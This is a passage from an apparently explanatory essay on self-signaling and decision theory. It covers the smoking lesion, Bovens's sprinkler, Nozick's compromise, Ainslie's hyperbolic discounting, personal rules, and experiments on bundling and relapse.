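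Ahmed has another argument that does not depend on people knowing their desires. Suppose a woman knows that if she abstains, it will be because smoking is bad news. By abstaining she learns that she avoids bad news, which has nothing to do with the lesion, so abstaining is no evidence about the lesion. Ahmed concludes that smoking isn't either. This is close to how people discount their own motives under a true interpretation. The example of the 100 people shows a gap in the argument. When all of them abstain out of fear, abstaining is uninformative, but smoking can still be bad news, because anyone who did smoke would probably have the liking for it.

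Schwarz offers a case in which abstaining remains good news. The gene gives its carriers a desire to smoke so strong that they would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. Everyone else enjoys smoking only slightly, if at all. A woman who lacks the gene but doesn't know it could find out by abstaining, since no carrier would abstain. In Bodner and Prelec's terms, this is a separating equilibrium. Evidential theory recommends that she abstain. Schwarz thinks this is bad advice, because she would give up a harmless pleasure to confirm something that was true anyway.

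### Bovens's sprinkler

The philosopher Luc Bovens doubts that self-signaling can justify a choice. Bovens, in *A Response to Prelec*, uses the difference between observing and intervening, which also separates reading a thermometer from heating it. He adapts an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In California, winter makes rain likely, and in summer people tend to turn on their sprinklers. Rain does a great deal for a bush and a sprinkler does a little. Bovens sets the sprinkler's contribution, δ, at 1/6, which gives the bush these chances of flowering:

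| | Sprinkler off | Sprinkler on |
|---|---|---|
| **Summer, no rain** | 0 | 1/6 |
| **Winter, rain** | 5/6 | 1 |

Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that it is probably summer, so the bush has a chance of about 1/6. If the sprinkler is off, it is probably winter and the chance is about 5/6. Seeing the sprinkler on instead of off is therefore bad news, because it lowers the estimated chance by about 2/3. But turning the sprinkler on does not change the season. It raises the chance by 1/6 in either season, from 0 to 1/6 in summer and from 5/6 to 1 in winter.

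Bovens then replaces winter with being among God's chosen, rain with going to heaven, and the sprinkler with a single pleasant sin. A Calvinist who observes himself sinning receives bad news, a drop of 2/3, but the sin itself adds 1/6 whether or not God has chosen him. Bovens adds the two figures to get −1/2, so a self-signaler does not sin. This sum counts the sin's contribution twice, because the drop of 2/3 already includes it. The news about whether God has chosen him is by itself a drop of 5/6, which makes the total −2/3. The correction does not change the choice, and Bovens acknowledges that his total only approximates Prelec's.

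He concludes that the model describes how people behave but does not show that they are rational, much as prospect theory describes how people misjudge probabilities. A rational person in this situation would turn on the sprinkler, or commit the sin.

Prelec wants to use the model for advice as well as description. He suggests that an analyst could tell a government what each policy would reveal about its society, such as whether neglecting orphans would show it to be heartless, and leave the decision to the government. Where the model predicts that everyone would act alike, he would also have the analyst say that any other choice poses too high a risk to the society's self-image. Bovens's argument counts against this last step. Bovens would support a scheme to help the orphans on these grounds only if rejecting it had further effects, for example if people came to think of their society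 as heartless and then stopped paying for other kinds of care.

Ahmed rejects the assumption that people can treat their own choices as interventions from outside. He argues that the world influences people's decision-making as much as it influences their digestion, so their choices are evidence, like any other event. Evidential theorists can also point out that people who follow their advice tend to do better. In the original lesion example, abstainers average −20 and smokers −70.

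Causal theorists reply that this compares people who started out with different chances. Smokers do better by 10 both among people with the lesion and among people without it. Schwarz gives an analogy with two buttons, marked "dark" and "blonde". Blondes win a million if they press the button that matches their hair, and dark-haired people win a thousand if they press theirs. Most people who press "blonde" leave rich, but a dark-haired person would win nothing by pressing it. An evidential theorist who can see her own hair would agree, so the analogy doesn't refute her theory. But it shows that a group's better average result is not enough to recommend what its members do.

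### Peace of mind as an effect

A causal theorist might still advise against smoking, because the worry it causes is a real effect. Bovens accepts this in the case of the Calvinist, who may lose his peace of mind if he sins. In the lesion example, smoking makes a person think she has an 80% chance of cancer instead of 20%. If living with that belief is worse by more than 10, abstaining has better effects. This fits Prelec and Bodner's description of diagnostic utility as the pleasure or pain of learning something about oneself. On that reading, a self-signaler with λ above 1/6 may be rational by causal standards.

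She is protecting a belief, though. Suppose she could take a pill that made her certain she was healthy but did nothing about the lesion. If she wants only peace of mind, the pill is better than abstaining, because she can take it and still smoke. But if she wants not to have the lesion, neither the pill nor abstaining helps. Evidential decision theory does not recommend the pill, because taking it is no evidence that she is healthy.

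Peace of mind therefore gives her a reason to abstain only in proportion to how bad the worry would be. Cancer may be worth −100 to her and some years of suspecting it −5, which is too little to outweigh the pleasure of smoking. The relief of abstaining also ends if she is diagnosed.

### Paying for a less informative warning

In 1981, the philosopher David Lewis accused evidential decision theory of an irrational policy of managing the news, which "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him but think Newcomb's problem is poor evidence for the charge, because some theories that give no weight to good news also recommend taking one box. They therefore devised a case that isolates the role of good news.

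Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. They show him a light in each of two rounds. Each light is either red or green, with a 90% chance of red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he would make the same choice each time he saw red. He now sees a red light.

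If John does not pay, his chance of torture is 90%. If he pays, the red light in front of him may be one that he rigged earlier, so it is weaker evidence of tails. His chance of torture is then about 86.7% in a version where the lights also vary in brightness, which avoids a dispute about how to reason when he is unsure which round it is. Evidential theory therefore recommends paying. Yet the kidnappers torture people who pay exactly as often as people who don't, because paying only makes people see more red lights, each of which is weaker evidence of tails.

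Evidential theorists can't answer here that their followers do better. The tickle defense doesn't help them either, because the evidence comes from John's action, not from a desire he could notice first. The case is very artificial, although Isaacs and Levinstein say it also works with twins in place of memory loss. Ahmed may not be troubled by it. His 2021 book already accepted that evidential theory recommends some options that "scramble their own signals of bad news", and he defends them. He would call a theory ostrich-like only if it told people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for instance with the pill.

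### Nozick's compromise

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that a rational person should give weight to both kinds of expected utility and to a third consideration, symbolic utility, which is the value of what an act stands for. The person chooses the act with the highest decision-value:

DV(a) = W_c CEU(a) + W_e EEU(a) + W_s SU(a)

In the smoking lesion, smoking is better by 10 causally and worse by 50 evidentially. Without the symbolic term, and with the causal and evidential weights adding up to 1, smoking is ahead by 10 − 60W_e, so the person should abstain when W_e is greater than 1/6. The threshold for λ is the same in Bodner and Prelec's model with fixed probabilities. But Nozick was proposing a rule of rational choice, so he would count as reasonable some of the behavior that Bovens thinks the model can only describe.

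An act can also have symbolic utility even when it reveals nothing. If everyone abstains from smoking, abstaining is no evidence about the lesion, but it may still stand for self-mastery. *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* (2008) defends the idea by comparing it with the work of Frank Ramsey, who helped found the theory of subjective probability in 1926. Ramsey had recognized that people may care whether a proposition is true regardless of what follows from it.

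A causal theorist will object to giving any weight to evidential utility, since that means sometimes choosing an action with worse effects because it brings better news. The formula also leaves the weights open, and much depends on them. In the lesion example, a person should smoke if W_e is 0.1 and abstain if it is 0.2.

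## Personal rules and the prediction of one's own choices

In the smoking lesion example, once people care enough about bad news, even those who like smoking give it up completely. They behave as if they were following a personal rule, a self-imposed policy of treating each choice as a test case. Bodner and Prelec's model can produce such rules even though nobody in it deliberately adopts one. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues instead that people keep rules because they use today's choice to predict their later ones.

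### Why the gambler stops altogether

In Bodner and Prelec's example, a gambler has a low, moderate or high taste for gambling. He does not know which, but hopes it is low. He can bet as much or as little as he likes.

With some invented numbers, suppose that the natural level of betting is $100 a month for someone with a low taste, $200 for a moderate taste and $300 for a high one. Betting more or less than this costs the square of the difference, measured in hundreds of dollars. A person with a moderate taste therefore loses 1 by betting $100 and 4 by not betting. Learning that one's taste is low is worth 0, moderate −1 and high −2. All three are equally likely at the start, and people interpret their actions truly. The stable monthly bets depend on λ, the weight they give to the news:

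| λ | Low taste | Moderate taste | High taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| 2 | $53 | $159 | $300 |
| 5 | $0 | $0 | $300 |
| 10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When λ is 0.5, a person with a moderate taste could pass for someone with a low taste by betting $100, but would lose 1 unit of utility to gain 0.5. So everyone bets at their natural level, and the amount reveals their taste.

When λ is 2, the same cut would gain him 2, so betting $100 would no longer be good evidence of a low taste. People with a low taste have to bet so little that he would not want to copy them, and he has to bet less than $200 to set himself apart from people with a high taste. Moderation is unstable because any amount that looks respectable is worth copying for someone with a stronger taste, which gives people with weaker tastes a reason to bet less, until they reach zero and can't go any lower.

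At λ = 5, people with low and moderate tastes both stop betting. Someone with a high taste would gain 7.5 in good news by joining them but lose 9 in enjoyment, so he still bets $300. Nobody bets $200, although a third of people would enjoy that most. If betting $200 were a sign of a moderate taste, people with a high taste would do it too, losing 1 in enjoyment to gain 5 in good news. At λ = 10, people with a high taste stop betting as well.

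As in the smoking lesion example, abstaining reassures nobody once everyone does it, but a single bet would look like proof of a high taste, because people with a high taste have the least to lose by betting. The rule stays in force because a year without betting doesn't convince someone that his taste is low, so he has as much to fear from a bet as he did at the start. If it did convince him, he could bet without learning anything bad. Prelec and Bodner compare this to compulsive hand-washing, in which washing never proves the hands are clean but failing to wash confirms they are dirty.

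The result depends on people always being able to bet a little less, and on there being only a few distinct tastes. If tastes varied continuously, even a slight wish for good news would move people off their natural levels, because someone with a slightly stronger taste could copy them while giving up almost nothing.

A yes-or-no choice need not produce a rule. Tom, the man in Prelec and Bodner's example who dislikes the thought of having a strong sexual appetite, can only give in or abstain. Suppose the risks of an encounter lower his utility by 2/3. Without a diagnostic motive, he gives in whenever his temptation is above 2/3, which happens 78% of the time. With a diagnostic motive (λ = 1), the threshold rises to 1 and he gives in half the time, so he is more restrained but still has no rule against such encounters.

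Tom would find it easier to abstain if he had to decide in advance. Suppose he must commit now to a choice about an opportunity that has a 30% chance of arising. The expected pleasure shrinks to 30%, but he learns just as much about his character from the choice, much as with the cheap pledges in Bodner's experiments. He therefore resolves to abstain however strong his temptation is. But if the resolution is not binding, he will still give in half the time when the opportunity comes. Prelec and Bodner argue that delay has the same effect, which would explain why people make good plans and then break them.

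### Bundles of choices

Ainslie has a more direct explanation for broken plans, which is that rewards become disproportionately attractive as they get close. Economists usually assume that a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, argues that the choices of people and animals fit a hyperbolic formula better:

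value = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day and a woman can have 5.5 now or 10 tomorrow. The 10 is worth 10/2 = 5 to her today, so she takes the 5.5. But if both rewards were five days further off, they would be worth 0.92 and 1.43, and she would prefer to wait. If each day of delay instead halved a reward's value to her, she would prefer the smaller one however far off both were.

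Other theories can also account for such reversals. The philosopher Arló-Costa (2005), in *Models of preference reversals and personal rules*, compared Ainslie's theory with several that seemed at least equally capable of doing so. But hyperbolic discounting also has an effect that Ainslie uses to explain willpower. Suppose the woman will face the same choice three times, five days apart. Today, the possible plans are worth

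Smaller reward every time: 5.5 + 5.5/6 + 5.5/11 = 6.92

Larger reward every time: 10/2 + 10/7 + 10/12 = 7.26

Smaller reward now, larger ones later: 5.5 + 10/7 + 10/12 = 7.76

If she had to choose once for the whole series, she would choose the larger rewards, because hyperbolic discounting reduces the value of distant rewards relatively slowly. (With exponential discounting, bundling the choices would make no difference.) But if she can choose each time, indulging now and reforming later looks best, and it will look best again in five days.

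She will therefore wait only if she takes today's choice as evidence about her later ones. Always taking the larger reward on the two later occasions is worth 0.85 more to her today than always taking the smaller one. Taken alone, waiting today is worth 0.5 less to her than giving in. Choosing to wait must therefore raise her probability of waiting later by at least 59 percentage points, compared with giving in. If she expects ten such choices in all, an increase of 26 points is enough.

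Ainslie calls this process recursive self-prediction, because a person's forecast of her later choices influences the choice on which she bases the forecast. He compares it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?* (Ainslie, 2007) describes a version for a lecture audience. Members take turns to say "cooperate", which earns everybody a dime, or "defect", which earns only the speaker a dollar. Each member plays only once, so nobody can be punished for defecting. But a defection makes later players expect less cooperation, which gives them less reason to forgo the dollar. Similarly, a person's later self will not retaliate against an earlier self for drinking, but may see less reason to stay sober.

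Ainslie therefore has his own reason to expect "never" to work better than "in moderation". A tempted person looks for a reason not to count this occasion, such as a birthday or New Year's Eve. The line between some drinking and none is easy to see, whereas a dieter has to eat something and can always redraw the line. Ainslie cites figures suggesting that most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit, but that only 5% of overweight dieters lose weight long term. These groups differ in many other ways, including biology, so the comparison is only weak support for his explanation. In Bodner and Prelec's model, by contrast, the gambler gives up moderate betting even if he can define the limit clearly, because people with a stronger taste for gambling would bet moderately too.

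### The angel and the smoker

In 1999, John Monterosso and Ainslie devised a thought experiment about a smoker who is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow on, whatever she does now. Refusing the cigarette would then be pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, she also has no reason to refuse, because one cigarette is harmless. Refusing seems worthwhile only while her future smoking is in doubt. Monterosso and Ainslie concluded that the cigarette matters to her as a precedent.

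It is less clear whether smoking the cigarette would only reveal that she will go on smoking or would also help to cause it. Prelec treats her future as already fixed. In his version, the angel has whispered the answer to the hand that reaches for the cigarette, but her conscious mind has not heard it. Learning that she will never smoke again is worth 2 to her. Her desire for this cigarette is 1 if she is destined to quit and 3 if she is destined to go on, perhaps because resignation produces craving. She therefore smokes it only if she will go on smoking, and either choice tells her the truth about her future. As in the smoking lesion, a causal decision theorist would see no point in refusing the cigarette for the sake of her health.

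In Ainslie's account, smoking the cigarette can change the smoker's future. If she gives in today, she expects to give in again, so refusing the next cigarette seems less likely to lead to good health and she has less reason to refuse it. She can therefore refuse today's cigarette for the effects of refusing as well as for what refusing reveals about her.

In *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), the economists Bénabou and Tirole built on Ainslie's work but added a fixed trait. In their model, a person has either strong or weak willpower and can discover which only by facing temptation. He later remembers what he did but not how strong the craving felt, so he has to infer his willpower from his actions.

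Suppose, using invented numbers that fit Bodner and Prelec's model, that a man faces the same situation on two days. Each morning he can take an easy option worth 3 or try to abstain from smoking. If he tries, he faces a craving in the afternoon. Holding out involves discomfort of 2 and brings later benefits of 8.5, while giving in brings 4, since a morning without smoking does some good. During the craving, the discomfort feels like 2.5 if his willpower is strong and 5 if it is weak. Holding out brings 4.5 more in benefits than giving in, so if only one day mattered, he would hold out with strong willpower and give in with weak willpower.

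On the second morning, the easy option is worth 3, but temptation makes it feel like 5. Trying is worth 6.5 if his willpower is strong and 4 if it is weak, so he tries only if he thinks there is more than a 40% chance that it is strong. If he remembered a lapse, he would know that his willpower was weak and would take the easy option, getting 3 instead of the 4 he would get by trying. If his willpower is weak, he therefore loses another 1 by lapsing on the first day, for a total loss of 5.5, which is more than the 5 he seems to lose by holding out. He holds out, provided that he starts with enough confidence in his willpower and would probably remember a lapse.

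In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a lapse would both reveal a weakness the smoker already had and cause him to stop trying. As with Bodner and Prelec's moral placebo, confidence improves his conduct without changing his willpower. But he values a good self-image only because it keeps his later self trying, whereas people in Bodner and Prelec's model can also value it for its own sake.

Bénabou and Tirole find Ainslie "elusive" about why misbehaving today should make misbehaving tomorrow more likely. Ainslie thinks their reliance on imperfect memory is a roundabout way to reach a conclusion he gets from hyperbolic discounting alone. His feedback process explains how confidence and resignation can each sustain themselves, but it explains less well why smoking one cigarette should turn a person's confidence into resignation. One possible explanation is that the person is uncertain about a lasting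 trait of their own.

### Refraining in order to see oneself refrain

Evidence that people produce for their own comfort is normally suspect, but less so when it concerns self-control. The philosopher Holton (2009) points out in *Strength of Will* that someone who behaves altruistically to think of himself as an altruist may not be one, whereas someone who refrains from smoking to think of himself as able to refrain has in fact refrained.

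A smoker who has refrained once can expect to refrain again only if he still wants to think well of himself the next time. If he does, his restraint is good evidence about his later behavior, even though it reveals little about how much he likes smoking. Prelec and Bodner likewise conclude that self-signaling can improve people's prospects even when it cannot improve their opinion of their character.

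### Evidence from bundles and relapses

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling in 2001. They first found a pair of sums for each student such that the student preferred the smaller one today to the larger one in six days, but reversed this preference when both were ten days further off. They then told students that they would face the immediate choice five times, at ten-day intervals. Bénabou and Tirole report how many switched to the larger, later sum:

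| What the students were told | Share who switched |
|---|---|
| They could choose freely each time | 33% |
| They could choose freely, but today's choice was the best indication of their later ones | 46% |
| They had to choose once for the whole series | 84% |

Choosing for the whole series made students more patient. In an experiment Ainslie and Monterosso published in 2003, rats also chose larger, later amounts of sugar water more often when one choice covered three trials, so the effect does not depend on human culture or reasoning.

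The evidence that people bundle choices by predicting themselves is weaker. Telling the students that today's choice indicated later ones raised the share who switched by 13 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bénabou and Tirole think that just expecting to face the choice again made some students link their decisions, which would explain the 33%. In a similar 2010 experiment by Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues, the suggestion made smokers more patient but not non-smokers. Ainslie has since acknowledged that such experiments use short series and small rewards, and that their results are not dramatic. He also doubts that controlled experiments can do more than "nibble at the edges" of a process in which people respond to their own forecasts.

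In 2019, Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann tried to observe self-prediction directly. They had 200 adults do long, boring tasks in two sessions a week apart, and asked them beforehand how much they expected the first session to change their plans and forecasts for the second. The participants showed little awareness that they would learn anything about their second performance from their first. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably did not treat their plans as resolutions. He may be right, but his theory still lacks a clear laboratory demonstration.

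Relapse offers evidence from more important choices. When alcoholics, dieters or smokers give in after a period of success, they often suddenly lose confidence that they can resist the next temptation, which psychologists call the abstinence violation effect. Stephen Maisto and colleagues found in 1977 that people had cravings after a drink when they believed it contained alcohol, whether or not it did.

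This fits Ainslie's view that resolve depends on confidence, but it also fits the other two explanations. A lapse may lower people's confidence because it reveals a weakness they already had, and that weakness, rather than the loss of confidence, may cause their later lapses. An experiment could separate these explanations by changing what people believe about a lapse while keeping the temptation the same.

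### Effort, and choices that cannot be calculated in advance

Bodner and Prelec's model leaves out the struggle that someone trying not to smoke usually feels. Prelec and Bodner concede that it is in an important sense not a theory of self-control, because it does not cover effort, willpower or inner conflict. It treats diagnostic utility as one more pleasure to add to the total, so a person with a strong enough wish for good news about themselves does the right thing "smoothly, without strain". People may even need self-control to act against that wish. Their example is a man who would benefit from joining a dating service but is put off by what he would learn about himself by signing up.

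Some people keep strict rules without strain. Reuven Dar and colleagues found in 2005 that Orthodox Jewish smokers, who never smoke on the Sabbath, had little urge to smoke that day, despite strong urges on other days. Ainslie can explain both this ease and the struggle other people feel. A rule takes little effort to keep when no exception is believable. When an exception is arguable, the person has to keep deciding whether it would count as a lapse, and risks finding out later that she fooled herself.

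People can also follow personal rules too rigidly. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson in which about a quarter of people chose a luxury such as a massage as a prize over cash of equal or greater value, saying they would otherwise have spent the money on necessities. Bénabou and Tirole's model can produce this rigidity when people can't tell whether an excuse was genuine and so treat even trivial indulgences as tests of their willpower.

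Ainslie objects more broadly that economists who model self-control try to calculate a single stable preference from a person's existing incentives. If people respond to their own forecasts, a small change in how they interpret a choice can reverse it. The objection applies to Bodner and Prelec where they use the plausibility rule to select one equilibrium. It applies less to Bénabou and Tirole, whose model allows several equilibria once it includes excuses. But they chose not to model self-control as an endlessly repeated game between selves with known willpower, partly because such a game has infinitely many equilibria.

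Ainslie accepts this indeterminacy and thinks it may be why people experience their will as free. The indeterminacy also makes his theory harder to test, since almost any choice fits some interpretation the person might have had. In the example of the three choices, a woman will wait today if she thinks doing so raises her chance of waiting later by 60 percentage points, but not if she thinks the increase is 58 points. Remembering that it is New Year's Eve could change her estimate enough to change her choice.
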